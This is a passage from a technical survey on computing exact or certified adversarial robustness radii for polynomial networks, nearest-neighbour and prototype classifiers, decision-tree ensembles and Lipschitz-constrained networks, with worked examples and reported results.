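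A hyperplane has ED degree 1, a circle 2, a parabola 3, and a hyperbola or non-circular ellipse 4. For quadrics in any dimension, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the ED degree depends on the number r of *distinct* nonzero eigenvalues of A. It is 2r for quadrics with a centre (such as ellipsoids), 2r + 1 for paraboloids, and 2r − 2 for singular quadrics (such as cones). Calculations made for other purposes agree with these formulas. *Projections onto hyperbolas or bilinear constraint sets in Hilbert spaces* (2021) treats a boundary whose only eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and gets an equation of degree 4 in any number of dimensions. *Projecting onto rectangular hyperbolic paraboloids in Hilbert space* (2022) adds a linear term and gets degree 5.

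Singular quadrics can be especially simple. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) includes a quadratic classifier with four inputs whose margin, after rotation, is z1² − z4². Its boundary is two crossing hyperplanes, and an input with z1 = 1 and z4 = 0 is 1/√2 from each of them.

For a polynomial network with one hidden layer and typical weights, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the ED degree is

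d · Σ (d − 1)^i, summed over i from 0 to m − 1,

where m is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of hidden units. For squared activations this is 2m. For cubic activations it is 9, 21 and 45 when m is 2, 3 and 4.

The number of hidden units matters because each unit depends on the input through a single weighted sum. With fewer hidden units than input dimensions, the scores depend only on those sums, and moving the input in a direction that leaves them unchanged adds distance without bringing it closer to the boundary. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, the formula equals the upper bound that Draisma and colleagues give for any boundary of degree d, so the network's structure no longer reduces the value below that bound.

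### Finding them all by homotopy continuation

Alexandr and colleagues compute the l2 radius of a polynomial network as follows.

1. For each rival class, write down the Lagrange conditions, which are n + 1 polynomial equations in z and λ.
2. Choose a start system, a similar set of equations with known solutions.
3. Gradually change the start system into the real one and follow each solution as it moves.
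4. Discard the solutions that are not real.
5. Take the smallest distance from x to a remaining solution, over all rival classes.

The third step is homotopy continuation. As a one-variable example, they solve x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0 by starting from x³ − 1 = 0, whose three solutions are known. As the coefficients change, these solutions move to 2, 1 + √3i and 1 − √3i. At each small step, the program extrapolates along the tangent of the path and corrects the result with Newton's method. If the correction fails, it tries a shorter step.

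The program has to follow complex solutions as well as real ones, because two real solutions can meet and become complex, or a complex pair can meet and become real. Complex paths could also collide, so the program multiplies the start system by a random complex number, which avoids collisions with probability 1.

The Lagrange conditions can miss the nearest boundary point when it lies at a sharp cusp, because the gradient can be zero there. For example, with the margin z2² − z1³ and the input (−1, 0), the nearest boundary point is the cusp at the origin, so the radius is 1. But the equations have no real solution, so the procedure would return an infinite radius. Networks with typical weights have smooth boundaries, so this problem arises only for exceptional weights, but a careful implementation should also check the points where the gradient is zero.

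Alexandr and colleagues timed their program on two-class networks with eight input units, trained to have known adversarial examples. The program took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per input with squared activations and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with cubic ones. The number of critical points did not predict the time very well at this scale. Cubic networks with 6 hidden units took slightly longer than those with 10, although the formula gives 189 critical points for the smaller networks and 765 for the larger ones.

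### How the cost grows

The number of critical points grows in proportion to m with squared activations, but with cubic activations it is 3(2^m − 1), so each additional dimension roughly doubles it. Ten dimensions give 3,069. A cubic network for MNIST images with at least 784 hidden units would have about 3 × 10^236, far too many to track.

Depth increases the ED degree further, because each hidden layer multiplies the degree of the boundary by d. If every layer is at least as wide as the input, a network with s hidden layers has the ED degree of a typical boundary of degree d^s. Narrow layers lower the ED degree by an amount that depends on their position. For three inputs and two hidden layers with cubic activations, Alexandr and colleagues computed 333 critical points when the layers had 3 and then 2 units, but only 81 when they had 2 and then 3. A narrow first layer reduces the whole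 problem to two dimensions, which a narrow second layer does not do.

Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang (2019), in *Euclidean distance degree of projective varieties*, call the ED degree a good indicator of the time needed to solve the nearest-point problem exactly. That is reasonable for methods that find every critical point, but it can overstate the difficulty of finding the nearest one. A typical quadric in 784 dimensions has 1,568 critical points, and the method with λ finds the nearest without computing the others. The ED degree is also specific to methods based on critical points, whereas *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) uses bounds on the second derivatives of the margin.

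Most of the tracked solutions are useless because they aren't real. Alexandr and colleagues study networks with random weights and one infinitely wide hidden layer. With a single input, the expected number of real critical points is d/√(2d − 1), out of d complex ones. For d = 50 this is about 5. With n inputs, the expected real count grows no faster than d^(n/2), while the complex count grows like d^n. Random polynomial systems behave similarly, in that the expected number of real solutions is often about the square root of the number of complex ones. This doesn't reduce the computation, since the program has to follow a path to its end to learn whether the solution there is real.

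One response is to train networks whose boundaries have a lower ED degree. Alexandr and colleagues tried this on a small two-input problem by adding a training penalty that pushed a quadratic boundary towards a pair of crossing lines. They report that the ED degree dropped from 4 to 2. But the ED degree falls only if the boundary becomes exactly singular, so a hyperbola that looks like two crossing lines still has four critical points.

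### Simplified attention modules

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, use attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence. Standard attention uses softmax, which is not a polynomial. Alexandr and colleagues therefore study "lightning self-attention", which omits softmax and makes every output a cubic polynomial in the inputs. They add a linear layer that produces two class scores and count the critical points for modules with 4 to 10 input numbers.

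The modules had fewer critical points than typical cubic boundaries with the same number of inputs, and the gap widened as the number of inputs grew. For 4 inputs, the largest count among the tested modules was 39, compared with 45 for a typical cubic. For 10 inputs, it was 1,155, compared with 3,069. The most restricted modules had only 7 or 12 critical points regardless of the number of inputs, because their scores depended on only a few combinations of the inputs. For a fixed number of inputs, the count generally grew faster with the size of the vector at each position than with the length of the sequence.

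These results are numerical and have not been proved. The program started from one known solution, varied the weights and the input around closed loops to find others, and stopped when it found no new ones. The modules are also tiny, and even the reduced counts grow quickly. It is unknown whether the savings continue at realistic sizes.

### What "exact" means for a curved boundary

The radius has a closed-form formula for linear classifiers and for a few curved boundaries. *Projection onto the parabola* (2025) gives an explicit formula for the nearest point on a parabola by solving a cubic equation. Finding the nearest point on an ellipse leads to an equation of degree 4, which also has a general solution using only arithmetic and roots.

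By the Abel–Ruffini theorem, no general formula in radicals exists for polynomial equations of degree 5 or more. *Local Model Feature Transformations* (2020) notes that, even with three inputs, projecting onto a quadric requires a root of a sixth-degree polynomial, or a fifth-degree one for a paraboloid, and so uses an iterative method.

One can still compute the radius to any desired precision. Halving an interval 50 times narrows it by a factor of about 10^15, and Newton's method is usually faster. The radius is "exact" in this sense, unlike the first-order estimate, whose error of 0.68 in the ellipse example would remain however many digits one calculated.

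A solution computed by homotopy continuation almost never has an imaginary part of exactly zero, so the program accepts it as real if the imaginary part is below a small tolerance. Accepting a complex solution by mistake can only make the reported radius too small, but rejecting a real one can make it too large, and the program might then certify an input that has an adversarial example within the stated distance.

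## Nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees

Nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees both divide the input space into cells with flat sides and predict a single class throughout each cell. The robustness radius is therefore the distance from the input to the nearest cell of another class. Computing the distance to one cell is usually easy, but finding the nearest one can be hard because there can be very many cells.

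A one-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the class of the closest one, here in l2 distance. The cell of a stored example contains the inputs that are closer to it than to any other example, and the cells form a Voronoi diagram. When inputs have two coordinates, one can compute the diagram and measure the distance from an input to each cell. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the time this takes for n examples with d coordinates grows roughly like n^(d/2), which makes it impractical for images. The paper computes the radius without building the diagram.

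### The distance to a bisector

Let a be a stored example of the predicted class and b one of another class. The points equally far from both form a hyperplane, the bisector of a and b. A point z is at least as close to b as to a when ‖z − b‖² ≤ ‖z − a‖². Expanding the squares cancels ‖z‖² and leaves a linear condition:

2(b − a)·z ≥ ‖b‖² − ‖a‖².

At x, the left side falls short by ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖². Dividing this by the norm of 2(b − a), as for any linear classifier, gives the distance from x to the bisector:

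D(a, b) = (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖).

If x is already closer to b than to a, the formula gives a negative number, and D(a, b) counts as zero.

To change the class, a perturbation must bring some b at least as close as every same-class example. In particular, some b must catch up with any given a, so the minimum of D(a, b) over b is a certified lower bound on the radius, and one can pick the a that makes it largest. Picking a separately for each b gives a bound at least as good:

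max over a of min over b of D(a, b) ≤ min over b of max over a of D(a, b) ≤ r(x).

For example, if x is at 0 on a line, with same-class examples at 1 and 3 and one example of another class at 4, computing the radius from the nearest neighbour alone gives (16 − 1)/(2·3) = 2.5. But the example at 3 is the closest to 2.5, so the class has not changed there. It changes at the bisector of 3 and 4, so the exact radius is (16 − 9)/(2·1) = 3.5.

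With only one b, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference. Now suppose the same-class examples are at −3 and 3 and the others are at −4 and 4. If a = 3, the distance is 3.5 for b = 4 and 7/14 = 0.5 for b = −4, so the minimum is 0.5. By symmetry, a = −3 gives the same minimum. Picking a separately for each b gives 3.5, which is again exact.

### One quadratic program per rival example

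In two or more dimensions, even the better bound can be smaller than the radius, because reaching all the bisectors at once may take a longer move than reaching any one of them. Let x be (0, 0), with same-class examples at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and one example of another class at (2, 2). The bisectors are the lines z2 = 1 and z1 = 1, each at distance 1. The class changes only when both coordinates reach 1, so the nearest boundary point is (1, 1) and the radius is √2.

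To find the exact radius, Wang, Liu and colleagues solve one problem for each other-class example b:

minimize ‖d‖² subject to 2(b − a)·(x + d) ≥ ‖b‖² − ‖a‖² for every same-class example a.

This is a convex quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time. The l2 radius is the smallest ‖d‖ over all b. The program needs no constraints for the remaining examples of other classes, because if one of them is closer than b, the class has changed anyway. For the l1 and l-infinity radii, the same constraints lead to linear programs.

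Earlier attacks on these classifiers moved the input straight towards an example of another class, which can be much further than necessary. Suppose the input x is at (0, 0), its nearest neighbour a is at (10, 0), and b, an example of another class, is at (10, 1). Moving x up by 0.5 reaches the bisector between a and b, while moving it straight towards b reaches the bisector only after about 5.02.

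MNIST has about 54,000 other-class examples for each test image, and each program has thousands of constraints. Wang, Liu and colleagues avoid solving most of the programs by using the dual of each one, which has one non-negative multiplier for each same-class example. The multipliers are weights for adding the constraints. In the example with √2, adding z1 ≥ 1 and z2 ≥ 1 with equal weights gives z1 + z2 ≥ 2, and this line is √2 from the origin. Any choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the distance to the cell of b, and the best choice gives the distance itself. Using only one nonzero multiplier gives D(a, b).

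Conversely, any d that satisfies the constraints of one program is a successful attack, so its size is an upper bound on the radius. The algorithm combines the two:

1. Sort the other-class examples by their distance from x.
2. Solve the program for the closest one to get a first upper bound.
3. Go through the rest in order. Skip b if D(a, b) exceeds the current upper bound for some a. Otherwise solve its program and keep the smaller value.

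Checking eight same-class examples in step 3 left an average of 2.53 programs per MNIST image, compared with about 25 without the sorting. Each program is also quick to solve, because the solver starts with all multipliers at zero and adjusts one at a time, and few are nonzero at the optimum (about 50 out of 7,600 in one test).

The table gives the average l2 values that Wang, Liu and colleagues measured on 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset.

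| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Certified lower bound from bisectors | 1.370 | 1.073 |
| Exact radius | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Attack using only the first ten programs | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Attack using only the first program | 1.530 | 1.142 |
| Attack on a smoothed copy of the classifier | 1.616 | 1.264 |
| Straight line towards a nearby example, best of ten | 1.755 | 1.413 |
| Straight line towards the mean of another class | 4.561 | 4.179 |

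The bisector bound is 8% too low on MNIST and 5% too low on Fashion-MNIST. The best straight-line attack overestimates the radius by 18% on MNIST and 25% on Fashion-MNIST. The exact computation took 178 seconds for the 100 MNIST images, only slightly longer than the attack on the smoothed copy.

The same paper compares the classifier with a small convolutional network under l-infinity perturbations of 0.1. On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier's error rises from 3.4% to exactly 27.1%, while an attack raises the network's error from 1.1% to 81.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, their errors under perturbation are similar, at 78.3% and 81.9% respectively. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't recommend nearest neighbours for harder images, where their accuracy is poor even without an attack.

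### Several neighbours

Many nearest-neighbour classifiers predict the most common class among the K closest examples. With two classes and K = 3, a perturbation changes the prediction if it brings two examples of the other class closer than all but one example of the original class. Each choice of those two examples and the one exception gives a separate quadratic program, and the number of choices grows exponentially with K. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore compute only bounds on the radius for K > 1.

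Their lower bound still uses the distances D(a, b). Let k = (K + 1)/2, the number of votes needed to win. For the prediction to change, at least k other-class examples must be among the K closest, leaving room for at most k − 1 same-class examples. Each of those k must then be at least as close as all but at most k − 1 of the same-class examples, which requires a perturbation of at least the k-th largest value of D(a, b) over a. Since k different examples must meet this condition, the k-th smallest of those values over b is a certified lower bound. Computing it takes about the same time for any K.

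The gap between the lower and upper bounds widens as K grows. On MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8, the average lower and upper bounds were 2.27 and 2.49 for K = 1, but 2.18 and 3.79 for K = 9. The upper bound comes from a greedy choice of programs, so it is unclear how much each bound contributes to the gap. These results therefore don't establish whether voting makes the classifier more robust.

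### Learned prototypes

A nearest-prototype classifier replaces the training examples with a smaller set of learned points, called prototypes, and predicts the class of the closest one. The bisector formula and the quadratic programs apply unchanged. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, prove a simpler bound for any norm, as long as the same norm measures both the distances to prototypes and the perturbation. Let A be the distance from x to the closest prototype and B the distance to the closest one of another class. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of size s raises A by at most s and lowers B by at most s. The class therefore cannot change while s is below

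(B − A)/2.

The classifier can obtain both distances when it makes its prediction, so the certificate requires almost no extra computation. Saralajew and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 15 seconds, the time that randomized smoothing, a sampling method, takes for a single image.

In l2, the bisector distance is never smaller than the simple bound (B − A)/2, because it equals that bound multiplied by (A + B)/‖b − a‖, and ‖b − a‖ is at most A + B. In the line example, the simple bound is 1.5, the bisector of the nearest neighbour gives 2.5, and the radius is 3.5. For one of the MNIST models of Saralajew and colleagues, the simple bound certified 34.4% of test images as correctly classified with an l2 radius of at least 1.58. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, computed the exact share for this model as 67.1%.

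Voráček and Hein first compute the bisector bound, then check whether the corresponding boundary point satisfies the constraints for all the other same-class prototypes. If it does, the bound is the exact radius and they don't need to solve a program. This check was enough to find the exact radius for 72% to 76% of the correctly classified images on a CIFAR-10 model, depending on the norm, but only 21% to 44% on their own MNIST model. Even on the MNIST model, they needed fewer than three programs per image on average, and computing the exact radius took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds.

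They also show that tractability depends heavily on the distance the classifier uses. With l2 distances, the bisectors are hyperplanes, and one can compute the exact radius in l1, l2 or l-infinity in polynomial time. With l1 distances, the bisectors are more complicated, and only the l-infinity radius is tractable, while the l1 and l2 radii are NP-hard to compute. With l-infinity distances, all three radii are NP-hard to compute, though useful lower bounds still take little compute.

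*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) extends the triangle-inequality argument to a learned distance that varies across the input space. If a perturbation of size s changes every distance by at most κs, the one-nearest-neighbour prediction cannot change if 2κs < B − A. For k neighbours, the theorem uses the gap between the distances to the k-th and (k + 1)-th neighbours instead. This keeps the whole set of neighbours fixed, which is more than a stable vote requires, so the resulting radius can be very small.

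Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of whether two photographs show similar things. The CIFAR-10 model above classified only 48.6% of test images correctly. Voráček and Hein reached 80.3% with LPIPS, a distance between the features that a fixed neural network computes for two images, and they could certify 40.5% of test images at the LPIPS radius they tested. But this certificate does not guarantee robustness to small pixel changes. The same classifier's accuracy was 0% under an attack that changed each pixel by at most 8/255.

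Dividing a certified radius in feature space by the feature network's Lipschitz constant L gives a certified radius in input space, as with linear classifiers on learned features. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, train networks to satisfy a chosen L by penalizing violations on noisy copies of the training images. Their MNIST model kept about 53% accuracy under a strong attack of size 0.2, while nearly all the models without the constraint failed. However, checking random samples does not prove that L holds everywhere around an input, so the radius is an estimate, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge.

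### A single decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of questions, each comparing one input coordinate with a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that gives the class. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with an interval (l_i, r_i] for each coordinate i, where the ends may be infinite. To enter the box, coordinate i must move by

u_i = max(l_i − x_i, x_i − r_i, 0),

and the distance from x to the box is the norm of the vector u. The robustness radius is the smallest such distance over all leaves with a different class.

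Suppose a tree first splits on whether x1 ≤ 5. If x1 ≤ 5, it predicts class A when x2 ≤ 2.8 and B otherwise. If x1 > 5, it predicts A when x2 ≤ 2 and B otherwise. The input (4, 1) is therefore classified as A. Reaching the B leaf on the same side of the first split requires the perturbation u = (0, 1.8), and reaching the B leaf on the other side requires u = (1, 1). The first leaf is closer in the l1 norm, so the l1 radius is 1.8. The second is closer in the l2 and l-infinity norms, so those radii are √2 and 1.

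Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute all the boxes in one pass down the tree. The root's box is the whole space, and each question splits one interval of the current box in two. If the pass also tracks the distance from the input to the current box, computing the l-infinity radius takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, extend the method to every lp norm.

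Limits on the input are easy to handle here, unlike for polynomial classifiers. Restricting each pixel to a range only shortens the intervals. If pixel values must be whole numbers, each coordinate can still move separately to the nearest allowed value in its interval.

### Sums of one-split trees

Practitioners usually combine many trees by adding up their scores. The simplest case uses decision stumps, which are trees with a single question. Since each stump looks at one coordinate, one can group the stumps by coordinate and write the total score as

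F(x) = g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d),

where each g_j is a step function. Say the model predicts one class when F is positive and the other when it is negative, and that F(x) is positive.

An l-infinity perturbation of size ε can move each coordinate independently by up to ε, so the lowest reachable score is the sum of the lowest values of each g_j within ε of x_j. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this to check exactly whether a prediction is robust at a given ε. The lowest score changes only when ε reaches another threshold, so testing the thresholds in order of distance gives the exact radius.

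In the other norms, the coordinates share a budget. Suppose the score is 4.5 and the input can cross three thresholds, on different coordinates:

- crossing the first takes a move of 3 and lowers the score by 4;
- crossing the second takes a move of 2 and lowers it by 2.5;
- crossing the third also takes a move of 2 and lowers it by 2.5.

In l-infinity, a perturbation of size 2 crosses the second and third thresholds, so the radius is 2. In l1, crossing the same two thresholds is again best and takes a total distance of 4. A greedy search would start with the first threshold, which lowers the score most per unit of distance, and would end with a total distance of 5.

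Choosing the best set of thresholds is a knapsack problem, in which one picks items with the highest total value within a weight limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues show that any knapsack problem can take this form. An item of weight w becomes a threshold at distance w^(1/p), and its value becomes the drop in the score. Checking robustness at a given distance is therefore NP-complete for every p strictly between 0 and infinity. The only other easy case is p = 0, where the size of a perturbation is the number of coordinates it changes. Every changed coordinate then counts equally, so sorting the coordinates by how much each can lower the score is enough.

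Knapsack problems are often manageable in practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divide the perturbation budget into small steps and build a table of the lowest score reachable with each budget, adding one coordinate at a time. They round in the attacker's favour, so the result is a valid certificate. On five datasets, with 20 stumps per model, the method ran 40 to 120 times faster than an exact integer program, and the share of test inputs it failed to certify in l1 was within 0.1 percentage points of the exact share.

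### Forests and boosted trees

Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of trees that each apply several tests, so the score no longer splits into one term per coordinate. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) prove in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that computing the radius for these ensembles is NP-hard in any norm. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r".

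A reduction from 3-SAT turns each clause into a tree that tests the clause's three variables. The clause is false on exactly one path through the tree. With 13 clauses, the leaf on that path has the value −13 and every other leaf has the value 1. The sum over all the trees is 13 if every clause is true, and negative if any is false. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. So it is already NP-complete to decide whether the ensemble ever predicts the other class, which is the same as deciding whether the radius is finite.

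Kantchelian and colleagues compute the exact radius with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has the following parts:

- A variable for each question is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Answers about the same coordinate must be consistent, so if x_1 < 2 is true, x_1 < 5 must be too.
- A variable for each leaf shows whether the perturbed input reaches it. Linear constraints select exactly one leaf per tree, in line with the answers.
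- One constraint requires the selected leaf values to add up to a score for the other class.
- The objective is the distance. The answers determine an interval for each coordinate, and the cost of moving into each interval is known in advance, so the p-th power of the distance is a weighted sum of the answers. The l-infinity norm needs one extra variable, which is at least as large as every coordinate's move.

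The program grows linearly with the size of the ensemble, but the solving time can grow much faster. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) measured exponential or high-degree polynomial growth in solving time with both the depth and the number of trees.

Kantchelian and colleagues used their program on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and a random forest had the smallest radii of all the models tested, even though they were far more accurate than the linear models. For a neural network and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, the comparison used the sizes of successful attacks, which are only upper bounds on the radius. The trees are therefore probably less robust than those two models, but this is not proved.

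They then trained boosted trees on adversarial examples that changed up to 28 pixels. The solver had not finished on this model after a day, so they reported the best attack it found within an hour. This attack changed many more pixels than were needed for the original trees, but it only gives an upper bound, so the true minimum may not have risen. In l1, l2 and l-infinity, the attacks were smaller than the original model's exact radii. Since the new model's true radii can be no larger than these attacks, the training made the model less robust in those norms.

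Tree ensembles can be robust. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested a random forest and boosted trees that detect attacks in network traffic. Under the strongest search, with perturbations of up to 0.5, they detected 99.3% and 99.2% of the altered attack traffic, respectively. The searches changed one coordinate at a time and could have missed combinations of changes, so the researchers also solved the exact integer program, which confirmed that the models were robust within the limits set on the perturbations.

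### Cells as cliques

An ensemble of trees also divides the input space into boxes. The inputs that reach a given leaf in each tree form the intersection of those leaves' boxes, which is itself a box. The exact radius is the smallest distance from x to a non-empty intersection whose summed leaf values give a different class. With K trees of n leaves each, there are up to n^K combinations of leaves to consider, although many have empty intersections.

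Chen and colleagues find the non-empty ones with a graph. Each leaf is a vertex, and an edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. If every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a point, because this is true of intervals on a line and each coordinate can be treated separately. So every clique with one leaf from each tree corresponds to a possible output of the ensemble, and *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) notes that the correspondence is one to one.

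The exact check takes time of order n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller, where d is the number of input coordinates. It runs in polynomial time if either the number of trees, K, or the number of coordinates is fixed.

For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues divide the trees into small groups, find the worst possible output of each group within the given distance, and add these outputs. The worst cases of two groups may require incompatible inputs, so the total may be worse than the ensemble's true worst case, but never better. Merging groups makes this bound more accurate, and the bound is valid whenever the merging stops. On a robustly trained MNIST model with 200 trees, the method verified 78% of test images at an l-infinity distance of 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the integer program.

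The method relies on the l-infinity ball also being a box. In other norms, boxes can overlap and each touch the ball even though their intersection lies outside it. For example, the regions z1 ≥ 0.8 and z2 ≥ 0.8 each come within l1 distance 1 of the origin, but their intersection is 1.6 away. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the distance to each intersection directly. On models with 20 trees, the share of inputs left uncertified was within 0.2 percentage points of the exact share.

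A certificate may also use a distance other than an lp norm. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) certifies ensembles in a metric based on the paths that inputs take through the trees, and warns against reading the result as robustness to arbitrary changes in the raw input. The path can change only when the input crosses a threshold, so a tiny change may alter it while a large change within one cell does not.

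### Ensembles restricted for fast verification

Another approach is to train only ensembles that are easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara et al., 2023) proposes "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees use well-separated thresholds for the same coordinate. If the thresholds are more than 2ε apart, moving a coordinate by up to ε can cross the thresholds of only one tree. An attacker therefore needs a separate change to the input for each tree whose vote they want to change.

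When the trees decide by majority vote, all votes have equal weight. One can compute the smallest perturbation that changes each tree's vote, sort these perturbations by norm, and add up as many of the smallest norms as a new majority requires (in lp, adding their p-th powers). This takes polynomial time. The argument holds only up to the chosen ε, so if no attack exists within that distance, the result is a certified lower bound on the radius rather than its exact value.

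Calzavara and colleagues obtain such ensembles by pruning ordinary ones. They report a limited loss of accuracy, and the pruned models were usually more robust than the originals. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees, where leaves contribute different amounts to the score. Choosing which trees to attack then becomes a knapsack problem again, and verification is NP-hard for every whole-number p, including 0, even with well-separated thresholds. Its algorithms for these norms run in pseudo-polynomial time, so they are fast when the numbers in the knapsack problem are not too large.

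## Networks built so that their scores bound the radius

Tree ensembles with well-separated thresholds are easier to verify, and a similar restriction works for neural networks. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of a network's scores limits how fast they can change as the input moves, so the scores at x give a certified lower bound on the radius. Computing this bound takes almost no computation beyond the prediction itself.

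### The basic certificate

Let g = f_c − f_j be the margin of the predicted class c over a rival j, and suppose that every such margin has Lipschitz constant at most L in the chosen norm. A perturbation of size s lowers g by at most L·s, so bringing it to zero takes a perturbation of at least g(x)/L. Taking the smallest margin gives

r(x) ≥ min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L.

Any proved upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can serve as L, but an estimate from sampled inputs cannot.

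Designers usually limit how much the whole score vector can change, instead of limiting each margin separately. The score vector is 1-Lipschitz in l2 if moving the input an l2 distance s moves the vector an l2 distance of at most s. The margin is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so moving the input by s changes the margin by at most √2·s.

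With scores of 2 and 1, the radius is therefore at least 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. In the worst case, the top score falls by 0.5, its rival rises by 0.5, and they meet at 1.5. The score vector has moved by √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.707. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), gives the general version for the lp norm, which replaces √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With the same scores, the radius is at least 1 if the network is 1-Lipschitz in l1, and at least 0.5 if it is 1-Lipschitz in l-infinity.

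Most conventional networks have a finite Lipschitz constant too, but Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, note that computing it exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that is easy to compute but can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs give a product of about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times smaller than the one the true constant would give.

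Without a known Lipschitz constant, a large margin is no evidence of robustness. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues plots the margins of two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. The margin of ResNet-56, a conventional network, was 10.2 at the image but fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. The other network, which is 1-Lipschitz, had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### When the bound equals the radius

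The bound is exact if and only if the margin over some rival falls at the maximum rate L along an entire straight path from x to the boundary. If the margin over the closest-scoring rival falls this fast, it reaches zero after a distance of g(x)/L, so the boundary is no further away than the bound. Conversely, suppose the nearest tie is at distance g(x)/L. If the margin fell more slowly than L on part of the segment leading there, it would have to fall faster than L elsewhere to reach zero by the end, which is impossible.

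For example, let L = 1 and suppose a margin of 1.5 falls at rate 1 for the first unit of distance and at rate 0.5 afterwards. The margin reaches zero at a distance of 2, but the bound is 1.5. A linear margin falls at a constant rate along any straight line, so with L = ‖w‖_q the bound matches the exact formula for linear classifiers.

The √2 version is exact under the stricter condition that the top score falls and the rival score rises at the same rate while every other score stays constant. Massena and colleagues point out that bounds of this kind are pessimistic because they allow for every change in the scores up to the limit, whether or not a permitted input produces it.

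### Scores that are distances

With two classes, a single score can give the exact l2 radius at every input. This score is the signed distance function, whose sign gives the class and whose absolute value is the l2 distance to the nearest input of the other class. In *The Signed Distance Function*, Boczko and Young proposed training classifiers to reconstruct this function. In their tests on linear problems, the method made half as many mistakes on average as standard support vector machines.

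*The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that the signed distance function is 1-Lipschitz. If two inputs have the same class, then by the triangle inequality their distances to the other class differ by at most the distance between them. If they have different classes, the segment between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the segment's length.

The gradient of the signed distance has length 1 almost everywhere, because moving straight towards the nearest boundary point reduces the distance by the amount moved. The exceptions include inputs with several nearest boundary points. For example, |t| − 1 is a signed distance that gives the same decisions as t² − 1, the score for which the first-order estimate failed. At t = 2, 0.5 and 0, its value is 1, −0.5 and −1, and the radii are 1, 0.5 and 1. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at t = 0, which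 is equally far from both boundary points.

However, a score whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere can still differ from the signed distance. Suppose that along a line the score falls from 2 to 1, rises back to 2 and then falls to 0, always with slope 1 or −1. The score at the start is 2, but the boundary is 4 units away. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues gives a condition that excludes such turns near the boundary. If the score is smooth and its gradient has length 1 throughout an open region containing the boundary, the score equals the signed distance close to the boundary.

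### Orthogonal layers and norm-preserving activations

A chain of any number of 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz. In l2, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Keeping this value at or below 1 is enough for a valid certificate. But a layer that shrinks vectors also shrinks margins, and the shrinkage accumulates over many layers. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

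The tutorial by Brau and colleagues distinguishes three ways to obtain orthogonal weight matrices. The first adds a training penalty for departing from orthogonality, which leaves the matrices only approximately orthogonal. The second computes an orthogonal matrix from parameters that training can change freely. The third starts with orthogonal matrices and adapts the training steps to keep them orthogonal.

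The block reflector layer that Lai and colleagues introduced takes the second approach. It turns a matrix V with linearly independent columns into

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Multiplying by W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W sends (3, 4) to (−4, −3), and both have length 5. A convolution applies the same small filter across an image. The layer uses a Fourier transform to reduce the convolution to a separate small matrix for each frequency, then makes each matrix orthogonal.

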